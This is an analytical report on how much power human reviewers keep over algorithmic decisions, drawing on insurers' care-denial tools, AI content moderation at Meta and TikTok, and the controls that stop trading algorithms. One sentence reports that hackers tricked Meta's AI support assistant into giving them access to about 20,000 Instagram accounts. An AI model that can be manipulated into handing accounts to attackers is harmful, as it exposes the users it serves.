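In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days that the nH Predict algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them, compared with 103 under the earlier target. If one caught pneumonia and needed five extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of four days early to meet the target.

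One real case manager had a larger caseload of 27 patients, including a man in his 80s with an estimate of 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, their total would be 459 days. The 3% target would allow almost 14 extra days for the whole group, and the 1% target would allow fewer than five.

A successful appeal could use up most of that allowance. Patients could appeal a denial to an outside contractor that settles Medicare disputes, and one former case manager said that winning gained them three or four days. This may be why supervisors were so interested in appeals. Amber Lynch, another former case manager, said her supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often and asked whether she was finding out why.

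The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. If a patient allotted ten days went back to hospital after three, that would free seven days for another patient. A case manager could therefore meet the target partly because some patients had done badly.

Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. In terms of the deterrence threshold, the target made each extension riskier for the case manager.

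UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses a tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to deny it. It said that medical directors base denials on Medicare's criteria, and that neither a tool nor a goal tied to a single metric determines coverage. According to naviHealth, the target was one of several performance measures, supervisors looked into the reasons when an employee missed it, and nobody applied it to individual patients. The last point is compatible with the former employees' accounts, because a case manager who has to bring down a total can only do so by shortening particular patients' stays.

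The outside contractor that heard appeals did not depend on naviHealth for its job, but its decisions often did not last either. A former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could start another review. She said a second denial almost always followed. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, had two denials overturned in July 2022 and lost his appeal against a third. He went home with a fever, and the next day an ambulance took him back to hospital, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis.

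NaviHealth said it may issue a new denial because an obstacle to discharge, such as a missing wheelchair ramp, has been resolved, or because it disagrees with the contractor. Either way, repeated denials favour the company. A family with a hypothetical 80% chance of winning each appeal would have a 51% chance of winning three in a row if the outcomes were independent.

### Amber Lynch's dismissal

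In the spring of 2023, naviHealth fired Lynch, an occupational therapist from Georgia. She said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. She blamed the late paperwork on the number of patients she had to handle each day. The company had put her on a performance plan and given her chances to improve, but she said that meeting the targets meant disregarding what patients needed.

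It is unclear from Lynch's account whether she would have kept her job if she had followed the algorithm more closely. The missed deadlines might have been enough to get her dismissed, or managers might have overlooked them in someone who met the target. Her disagreements were also partly with Medicare's rules. When a 78-year-old man could not yet climb the stairs in his home after knee surgery, a manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them sitting. Lynch found this appalling, but she said the rules did not seem to support a longer stay.

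Two other former case managers, who asked for anonymity, described similar pressure. Three people who left unhappy are a small and unrepresentative sample of about 2,000 staff, but the target is documented in one employee's list of goals and in a presentation to a larger group. Even if the deadlines were the real reason for Lynch's dismissal, colleagues who blamed the target would have become more reluctant to ask for extensions.

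### More discretion for some reviewers

In late 2023 naviHealth gave a related group of reviewers more freedom. These clinicians, mostly nurses and therapists, handle prior authorisation, meaning requests to approve care before it starts. Under the company's rules, they could not approve rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes, or for patients with certain wounds or cognitive impairments, and had to send these requests to physicians. One current and one former employee said the physicians almost always refused them. NaviHealth disputed this, but also said it did not know its denial rates.

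On 8 November 2023, managers told these reviewers that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters" and could use more of their own judgement. At the time, a Senate subcommittee was investigating denials by Medicare Advantage insurers, and the federal agency that runs Medicare was about to start auditing them under new rules. NaviHealth said this scrutiny had nothing to do with its decision, and that an internal review had found frontline staff could handle more of the cases.

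The timing makes outside pressure a plausible cause of the change but does not establish it. The change also does not show that these reviewers had been afraid, because a written rule had taken away their formal authority to approve certain requests. Ross and Herman do not report whether approvals rose afterwards or whether the 1% target for case managers changed.

A single instruction had widened the reviewers' authority, so a later one could narrow it again. The new discretion also had limits. Reviewers could approve care for nursing-home residents if InterQual, another algorithmic tool, determined that the patients met Medicare's criteria. UnitedHealth had bought the company behind InterQual in 2022.

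### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Patients and their families filed a proposed class action against UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died.

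The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is an allegation in the complaint, according to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry. It is based on the share of appealed denials that were overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. That is worrying for the 20, but it doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

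In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's insurance documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions, and the question is whether the company kept to this when it allegedly used AI. The case therefore depends on whether physicians had real authority or only formal authority. UnitedHealth says that a physician makes every denial without relying on nH Predict, while the plaintiffs allege that the algorithm decided instead. In Walter's case, a medical director did use the tool's output when he cited the 16.6-day estimate, but that was before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth and involved a different insurer.

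The plaintiffs asked for records of how naviHealth evaluates, pays and disciplines its staff. UnitedHealth Group objected that care coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. It offered its criteria for evaluating medical directors and documents showing that the directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

Even a medical director with no target to meet could deny more care because of pressure on coordinators. A coordinator who is afraid to approve more days will refer the case instead, so the pressure changes which cases the medical director sees and what recommendation comes with them.

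The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March rejected UnitedHealth's objection in part. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins found the documents about coordinators "directly relevant". She ordered the company to produce records, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-hospital care. She also granted access to documents about the company's internal AI Review Board's review of nH Predict. She refused to order the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees or the algorithm's source code, and she left for later the question of whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage.

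The starting date matters because UnitedHealth's plans did not use naviHealth until July 2019. Elkins reasoned that changes in incentives, discipline and denials after that date could be circumstantial evidence for the plaintiffs. She cited an October 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Such a rise could have come from pressure on reviewers or from a legitimate effort to stop paying for unnecessary care, which UnitedHealth Group says Medicare expects of private plans.

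The records may also be incomplete. UnitedHealth told the court that personnel records do not include managers' notes, so they may lack informal reprimands and the reasons for a dismissal. Much of the pressure that former employees describe came in conversations with supervisors.

Later rulings have dealt with procedure. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth longer to produce the documents. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking it to certify a class, and 6 December 2027 as the approximate date for the case to be ready for trial.

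These dates may change. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, Elkins extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and told the parties to propose changes to the other deadlines. She also let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices they paid under rates filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs had opposed this in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). One of their measures of damages is the extra premium members paid for human review they allegedly did not get, so the defence could affect how much they recover, though it has no bearing on whether case managers were afraid to disagree.

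### Batch denials and speed targets at Cigna

Doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had little occasion to disagree with its software. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness, and flags mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

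One of these claims was for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The patient, a physician, appealed twice, and an independent reviewer decided seven months after the test that it had been necessary. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the system denies no care because the review happens after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. If the former employees are right, doctors using PxDx had formal authority over each claim but lacked the information to exercise it. Fear would hardly affect their decisions, because they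 would not have formed an opinion about a claim whose file they never opened.

*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna from 2005 to 2022, opened the files on cases that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. She found errors that could have led to wrongful denials. One nurse had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn's, and another had recommended refusing a scan after recording the wrong part of the body.

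Day was willing to limit coverage. Earlier in her career she had written a policy against the overuse of an expensive immune treatment, which she said saved Cigna millions of dollars and earned her bonuses. But checking cases carefully was slow, and in October 2020 the company put her on a performance plan that required her to raise her productivity score to at least 70% or face possible dismissal.

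Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score. Rucker and Armstrong multiplied the number of cases a doctor handled by the time Cigna allotted to each type, then divided the result by the hours the doctor worked. Their formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors on the company's monthly dashboards for early 2022. Cigna allotted four minutes to each request for prior authorisation, so a doctor who handled only these could spend an average of 5.7 minutes on each and still score 70%. If accepting a nurse's recommendation took two minutes and investigating it took 15, that doctor could investigate two cases in every seven.

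Cigna said that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, that the reporters' copy was inaccurate and that their formula might be too. It described Day as a "disgruntled former employee" and said the performance plan was meant to help her meet basic standards. The 70% target was slightly below the median for medical directors, which supports Cigna's view that the demand was not extraordinary. It also suggests that almost half of her colleagues worked more slowly than Cigna required her to.

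The company also argued that pressure for speed could not encourage denials, because the fastest way to work would be to approve everything. Day and another former medical director said denying was faster, because nurses had already drafted the wording of the denials and a doctor only had to paste it in. A deadline therefore favours whichever decision has already been drafted, even if no manager tells the doctor which to choose.

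Day's case is better documented than Lynch's, with emails, a written evaluation and a recorded call in which her supervisor kept returning to her productivity. It is less directly relevant to AI because the recommendations she questioned came from nurses. Cigna did not fire her, but it lost a careful reviewer when she retired in 2022, after taking leave for depression and coming back to the same demands. Replacing her may not have been hard. Many states require medical directors to be licensed physicians, but ProPublica notes that insurers otherwise generally decide who is fit for the job.

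### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

Public authorities have similar problems with reviewers who rarely depart from an algorithm. Spanish police officers, for example, overrode VioGén's recommendation in only 5% of cases. An override rate is the product of how often reviewers disagree with the system and how often they act when they disagree, so a 5% rate could mean that officers rarely disagreed, or that they disagreed often but rarely acted on it.

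| Cases in which the reviewer disagrees | Disagreements that lead to an override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |

In the first row, officers are free to act and nearly always agree with the tool, while in the last row they think it is wrong half the time and usually keep quiet.

At the Polish job centres, overwork and poor training make advisers disagree with the algorithm less often, while managers who discourage or prohibit overrides make them less likely to act when they do disagree. Unclear guidance could have either effect. In an office that forbids overrides, more training might therefore lead advisers to disagree more often but leave the number of overrides almost unchanged.

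To tell whether reviewers deferred out of fear or agreement, an investigator needs some record of what they thought before they decided. NaviHealth's internal messages are such a record, since staff wrote that patients on intravenous antibiotics should stay and then saw the company stop paying. A change in the pressure on reviewers can also help. If an employer dropped a target and the same people immediately began overriding the system more often in similar cases, agreement could not easily explain their earlier restraint.

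The documents in the *Lokken* case may allow a comparison of this kind, because they cover the years before and after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. But former employees said the purchase also brought in many new clinicians and standardised their training. A fall in extensions after 2020 could therefore mean that experienced case managers had become afraid to disagree with the algorithm, or that new ones had learned to trust it.

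## What happened to content moderators as AI took over their work?

Content moderators decide whether posts on a social network break its rules. The companies that employ them have said openly that they want AI to do much of this work. An automated check could weaken reviewers in other fields just by being available, and in content moderation it is already in use. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, interviewed Lynda Ouazar, who spent three years at TikTok removing pornography, terrorist material, child sexual exploitation and animal abuse. Ouazar said that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses.

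### A moderator's power over one post

Suppose someone uploads a video that mocks a terrorist group by imitating its propaganda. Software first estimates how likely the video is to break the platform's rules. If the estimate is above 95%, the platform removes the video without human review, and if it is below 20%, the video stays up. A moderator reviews the cases in between, along with posts that users report. She recognises the joke and leaves the video up. An auditor may check her decision later. If she had removed the video, its maker could have appealed to another reviewer.

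The moderator can veto a removal that the software proposes or take down a harmful video that it missed, but only one post at a time. She cannot change the rule on terrorist propaganda or the two limits that determine which posts she sees. If the company lowers the upper limit from 95% to 80%, she no longer reviews the cases between the two, even though her job description hasn't changed.

She also has little time. TikTok's London moderators often had as little as six seconds for a decision, according to *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, a press release from Foxglove, a non-profit that supports moderators in legal cases. Software tracked their "utilisation rate" and penalised them if they did not move the mouse or interact with the screen within fixed time limits, whatever they were watching. At six seconds per decision, a satirical video that takes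 a minute to understand uses up the time for ten videos.

### Audits and contractors

TikTok's Content Quality Analysts in London mainly reviewed the decisions of outsourced moderators overseas, assessed their performance and trained them, according to Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* (2026). Such audits help platforms treat identical videos the same way and catch careless moderators.

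Audits can also discourage independent judgment if a moderator is scored on how often her decisions match the auditor's. Suppose she is 80% sure that a video is harmless satire, but she thinks there is a 70% chance that the auditor, who does not know its dialect, would remove it. Removing the video gives her the better chance of matching the auditor, and this would be true even if she were 99% sure that it was harmless.

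Moderators learn to remove more or less content depending on how strict their auditors are, whereas a target for shorter nursing-home stays pushes in only one direction. The score measures accuracy only to the extent that the auditors are accurate. A platform could limit the damage by letting moderators contest a mark and having a third person settle the dispute without knowing who made which decision.

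Many moderators work for outside contractors rather than for the platform. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has paid companies such as Accenture to supply moderators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). A contractor has to please the platform to keep its contract, so it has a reason to enforce whatever score the platform uses. A moderator who thinks a rule leads to bad decisions has to complain to an employer that did not write the rule and cannot change it.

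Organising with colleagues can be risky too. In Turkey, moderators who lost their jobs reviewing TikTok videos for Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing company, sued it, claiming that it fired them for trying to unionise, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings* (2025). Their claim isn't about their decisions on particular videos, but moderators without a union have fewer safe ways to object to a rule or a target.

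### Meta's product risk reviewers

Other employees at Meta had far more power than moderators. For years, teams of reviewers assessed whether new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. Meta could not release an update to its billions of users until these reviewers had approved it.

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) revealed internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risks and sets requirements. The team then verifies for itself that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to request it.

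The people who want to launch a product therefore also decide whether anyone else can object. They have more freedom than staff who shop for a lenient reviewer, because they can go without one. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

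Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. The documents show that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. An audit may lead Meta to correct a bad decision, but an audit after launch cannot prevent harm that has already occurred.

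There is a reasonable case for automating some reviews. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, said automated flagging could reduce duplicated effort because "humans can only do so much in a period of time", though she wanted people to check the systems. Krieger also saw room to streamline the process. Suppose a company makes 1,000 updates a year, 100 of them with serious risks, and its reviewers can examine only 100 properly. With good sorting, every serious update gets a careful human review. But if product teams do the sorting and refer only 40 of the serious ones, the other 60 launch without review by anyone outside the team.

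Legal obligations may have affected where Meta made the change. Current and former employees told NPR that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, requires Meta to carry out privacy reviews of its products. Meta still planned to automate most of them. For the European Union, however, Meta said in an internal announcement that its headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions and oversight. According to NPR, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to police themselves more strictly. The risk of penalties could explain the exception, but the announcement does not show that individual reviewers in Ireland can block a launch.

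### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It said it would deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed existing methods. It considered AI well suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. It said people would still play a key role in the most critical decisions, including appeals from users whose accounts Meta had disabled and reports to law enforcement.

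By June, large language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, according to a Financial Times investigation described in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share to about 90% for some types of content by the end of the year; The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the planned share above 90%. These percentages count requests, not jobs, although Hutchinson's headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), applies the figure to staff. The first people to lose work were contractors whose employers' contracts were not renewed. The Financial Times's sources said the change would save Meta billions of dollars and help pay for its AI investments. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to quality.

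Meta had even larger plans for its whole workforce. Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) that executives met in January to plan a reorganisation in which small groups of employees would oversee virtual workers. Some scenarios would have cut many teams by up to 60%, with layoffs in May and November. Meta laid off 10% of its employees on 20 May but called off planning for the November round. By then employees were in open revolt, investors were asking what the spending on AI had achieved, and internal data suggested that AI agents were not raising productivity as much as executives had hoped. The sequence of events does not show which of these problems changed Zuckerberg's mind.

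Some moderation teams still became much smaller. In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds and left "skeleton teams", according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24. Those cuts are several times larger than the company-wide cut of 10%, although they describe particular groups and not moderation as a whole. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, describes an employee who repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed. The right to report a recurring software mistake is of no use to a moderator if the team that would fix it is gone.

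### What Meta's test results leave open

In response to critics, Meta told the Guardian that its new AI systems make, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing the rules and find 10% more actual violations. If the comparison is fair, keeping a human reviewer on every case would leave more harmful posts online and take down more harmless ones. Moderators would also have to watch more disturbing material.

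In March Meta had reported that the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also said they stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing team had caught, and helped reduce user reports about fake accounts of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. In the announcement, Meta did not say how many posts it had tested or how many scam attempts still got through.

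An average improvement of 13% can hide a decline in the cases where human judgment matters most. Suppose human moderators make 1,000 mistakes, 900 on routine posts and 100 on difficult ones such as political satire. The numbers in this table are invented, but they produce the same average improvement as Meta's tests.

| Type of post | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
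| Routine | 900 | 720 | 20% fewer |
| Difficult | 100 | 150 | 50% more |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | 13% fewer |

Meta's figures suggest that the change in mistakes varied widely between categories. If mistakes fell by more than 60% for sexual solicitation but by only 13% on average, they must have fallen by less than 13%, or risen, in at least one other category. This holds only if Meta calculated both figures the same way, which it has not made clear.

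The total number of errors can also rise while the error rate falls. If the systems make 13% fewer mistakes per decision but make 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes stays about the same. If they make more decisions than that, the total rises. Software cheap enough to run on every post could easily exceed a 15% increase.

Meta's comparison also depends on which people it measured the systems against and who decided what counted as a mistake. Contract moderators with a few seconds for each post are a weaker standard than experienced staff with time to look up the context. If auditors defined the right answer, a system that had learned their preferences would score well even where they were wrong. The Financial Times reported the same 13% and 10% in June, around the time Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini models to its own Muse Spark. In November Meta repeated the two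 numbers as the results of its "latest tests". It is unclear whether they apply to the model that now makes the decisions.

Employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. Meta had said in March that they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt quickly to slang and regional code words. Publishing results by language would help settle the disagreement. Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked for something similar in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less harm to reviewers, but urged Meta to share how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. They also called for regular audits and independent oversight, whether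 people or machines make the decisions.

### Training on moderators' decisions

According to heise, Meta trained the language models partly on human reviewers' rulings on appeals. Each ruling pairs a post with a decision, and training makes the model's decisions match the reviewers' more often. Appeals are useful for this because a second person has looked at a disputed case.

A moderator's past work makes her cheaper to replace. Her knowledge of local slang or a group's coded jokes once gave the company a reason to keep her, but after she has applied it to thousands of posts, the company can keep much of it in its records when she leaves. She can hardly withhold that knowledge, because she would have to make bad decisions on purpose, which would lower her audit scores.

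The model also learns the habits that moderators' working conditions produced. If moderators removed satire because their auditors did, a model trained on their records will learn to remove it too. If the company then tests the model against the same auditors, its decisions will match theirs.

Meta would still need fresh human decisions as language and events change. If it sent moderators only the posts its model classified with low confidence, their rulings would improve the model on those posts, but nobody would notice its high-confidence errors. To catch those, the company would also have to show moderators a random sample of all posts. Meta says that experts will train, oversee and evaluate its systems. An expert whose evaluation could delay a system's release would have more power than any moderator, since one decision would affect millions of posts. Some employees told the Financial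 Times that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance and was moving too fast, which Meta denies.

### Appeals with fewer people

An appeal helps a user mainly because somebody new looks at the case. If a platform sends the post back to the model that removed it, with the same information, the model will usually make the same decision. Letting the user explain the context or using a different model could help, but an appeal to a person is most valuable for mistakes that the software makes consistently.

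The person reviewing an appeal needs time to consider it. Suppose 30 reviewers each settle 100 appeals a day, just enough to handle the 3,000 that arrive. If the company cuts the team to ten, it can let the backlog grow by 2,000 appeals a day, give each appeal a third of the time, or let software settle most of them. If automated moderation also removes more posts, the number of appeals will probably rise as the team shrinks.

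Meta says people can appeal when they think it has made a mistake. Employees told the Guardian that users now have limited options and find it harder to get mistakes corrected. One said that even for someone who knows a Meta employee, it is "very difficult to get through to someone" who can help, particularly in a nuanced case. Both claims could be true, because a user may have the right to appeal without getting a careful second decision. When Meta promised in March to keep people involved, it mentioned appeals about disabled accounts but not appeals about single posts.

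Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a monthly rate about six times as high. The increase fits what the employees described, but more users may have learned where to report a takedown, and some of the removed accounts may have broken the rules. The count also does not show how many of the decisions AI made. Meta denies political bias.

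Users with account problems also increasingly deal with Meta's AI support assistant, which can show them their appeal options and what happens next. But Hutchinson reports that hackers took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot into giving them access.

### TikTok's cuts in London

TikTok began cutting its British moderation staff before the dispute that made the cuts widely known. In October 2024 it told at least 125 of the about 500 people in its moderation and safety division that they might lose their jobs, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024).

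On 22 August 2025 TikTok told its London trust and safety team that a restructuring would end moderation work there. The team had planned to vote on 29 August on whether to form a union with United Tech and Allied Workers, The Independent reported. About 400 moderators lost their jobs before Christmas, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026). Former moderators brought a claim in an employment tribunal, arguing that the company had dismissed them unfairly and broken trade union law.

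TikTok called the claim "baseless". It said the changes were part of "a wider global reorganisation" of its safety work that made use of technological advances, according to Sky News' *TikTok faces legal action over moderator cuts*. The dispute was still going on in November 2026, when Elton described the dismissed workers as fighting back.

The timing supports the workers' suspicion, as does TikTok's June 2025 announcement that it would add more than 500 jobs in Britain, though those jobs were not necessarily in moderation. Foxglove also cites internal documents from May showing plans for human moderation in London until at least the end of 2025. Most of the moderators apparently left around then, so the documents are weaker evidence of a sudden change of plan than they first appear. The 2024 cuts support TikTok's account of a longer reorganisation, but they do not rule out hostility to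 the union, because the union says London staff had been organising for three years by early 2026.

It is also uncertain how far AI replaced the moderators. Julio Miguel Franco, one of TikTok's UK moderators, accused the company of moving the jobs to countries where it could pay people less. According to Foxglove, TikTok stated in internal documents that some kinds of moderation required human judgment because of their complexity and volume.

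In January 2026, TechRepublic reported TikTok's claims that it removed 91% of rule-breaking content automatically and that AI tools had cut moderators' exposure to graphic content by 76% in a year. That reduction is a real benefit in a job that exposes people to violence and abuse. Elton reports that in the second quarter of 2026, automated systems accounted for more than 97% of over 188 million removed videos. The remaining 3% would be about 5.6 million videos, or 62,000 a day.

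The automated share of removals can rise even if the software has not improved. If software removes 910 harmful videos and moderators remove 90, the automated share is 91%. If the company then dismisses some moderators and the rest find only 28, the share rises to 97%, although the software still removes 910. The other 62 harmful videos stay online, and the figure does not count them. TikTok's software may well have improved too, but to show this the company would have to estimate how many harmful videos remain online.

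Four former Content Quality Analysts, who audited moderators, filed a second tribunal claim, which *TikTok facing second union busting lawsuit in the UK* (Cloete, 2026) reported in February. According to Foxglove, TikTok told the analysts in September 2025 to apply for places in a new team of "AI Data Operations Specialists". The job description was almost identical to their existing one except for an "AI Element", although they already used TikTok's AI tools. TikTok accepted some non-members but none of the union members who applied. It then made the remaining 11 analysts, all union members, redundant.

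If this account is right, TikTok used a change in technology to choose which overseers to keep, based on their union activity rather than how often they disagreed with decisions. Ouazar, one of the four, said managers began to question her performance only after she became active in the union, and described a "culture of fear and concealment".

### Lost vetoes and lost jobs

Meta's risk reviewers are the clearest evidence of a lost veto, although NPR does not report that any of them lost their jobs. They had been able to hold up a launch, but the new process let product teams go ahead in most cases without asking them. The documents establish this loss of formal authority, but not how often the reviewers had refused a launch or whether managers had respected their refusals, so the reviewers' real authority may have been smaller than the old rules suggested.

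Moderators at Meta lost their say over individual posts wherever a model took over the decision. Their say was already limited, because they had to apply rules that the company wrote and could change. Moderators who still have jobs may no longer decide what happens to most posts, while those whose employers lost their contracts have lost both their jobs and their say over posts.

The evidence from London is mainly about jobs. If TikTok gave the work to moderators in another country who had the same powers, the veto passed to them. It would have become weaker if they were easier to dismiss or had to work even faster, but the tribunal claims are about unions and redundancy and include no comparison of decisions before and after the move.

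None of these reports shows that fear of replacement made a moderator decide differently about a post. Evidence could exist in TikTok's records from August to December 2025, when London moderators kept working while expecting to lose their jobs. They might have become more independent, since disagreeing would hardly have made losing their jobs more likely.

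## Can compliance staff stop a trading algorithm?

Banks and brokers trade with algorithms that can send hundreds of orders a second, so nobody can approve each one. Many of these algorithms follow fixed instructions and do not use AI, but their overseers, like moderators and case managers, may see that something is wrong without being able to stop it. Financial regulators have written detailed rules about who must be able to intervene, and after serious failures they publish minute-by-minute accounts of what each team saw and did. Compliance staff, who make sure that a firm obeys the law, are only one of the groups involved.

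### From the algorithm to the exchange

Suppose a pension fund asks a bank to sell a million shares in one company. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so a trader enters the order in the bank's system and chooses an algorithm to spread the sale over the day. The algorithm cuts this large order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders, and a router sends each one to an exchange. A common choice is a VWAP (volume-weighted average price) algorithm, which sizes the child orders according to how much the stock usually trades at each time of day.

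The bank can stop the sale at three points. Pre-trade limits block certain orders, such as ones that are too large, before they leave the bank. Real-time monitoring lets staff watch the orders as they execute and step in if something looks wrong. A kill function cancels every order that has not yet executed, but it cannot recover shares that the algorithm has already sold.

Trading speed makes the later stops much less useful than the first. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which explains the British bank regulator's fine on Citigroup's London broker, describes a fault in May 2021 that generated about 600 orders a second in a single share. An outside exchange noticed at 14:27. A Citigroup IT team asked a trading desk for approval and cancelled the parent order by 14:45, when the system had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second, about 650,000 of them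 came in the 18 minutes after the exchange noticed. It is unclear how much of that time the IT team spent waiting for approval.

Citigroup ran the algorithm without limits by accident. In January the business had asked technology staff to switch off some checks that another system already performed. A software bug then also disabled the controls on duplicate orders, volume and price. The staff who monitored the algorithm received no alert, because the control that should have triggered it was off.

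### Who controls each stop

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates brokers and exchanges. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let clients trade through their connection. Brokers' controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or are duplicates.

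The rule, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, generally requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of these limits, so a hedge fund that trades through a broker cannot loosen them itself. The rule is much less specific about who controls them inside the broker. It requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, treats regular testing as the basis for that certification.

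The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) set out the European Union's equivalent, a technical standard called RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018. Britain kept a copy after leaving the EU, published as *General Organisational Requirements*. RTS 6 covers people in more detail than the American rule does.

| Where trading can stop | US Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
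| Pre-trade limits | The broker has direct and exclusive control | The firm sets them; releasing a blocked order takes a check by the risk management function and approval by a designated person |
| Real-time monitoring | Surveillance staff must get immediate reports of completed trades | The trader in charge and an independent risk function both monitor, with alerts within five seconds |
| Kill function | No specific requirement | The firm must be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |

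Under RTS 6, a firm may release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, and only temporarily and for a specific trade. The people who monitor trading for the risk function may work for the firm or a contractor, but they must be able to challenge the trader and must not be subordinate to him. This protects them from the person most obviously likely to resent an interruption, but senior managers may ultimately oversee both, and the rule does not stop them from replacing a strict risk manager with a lenient one.

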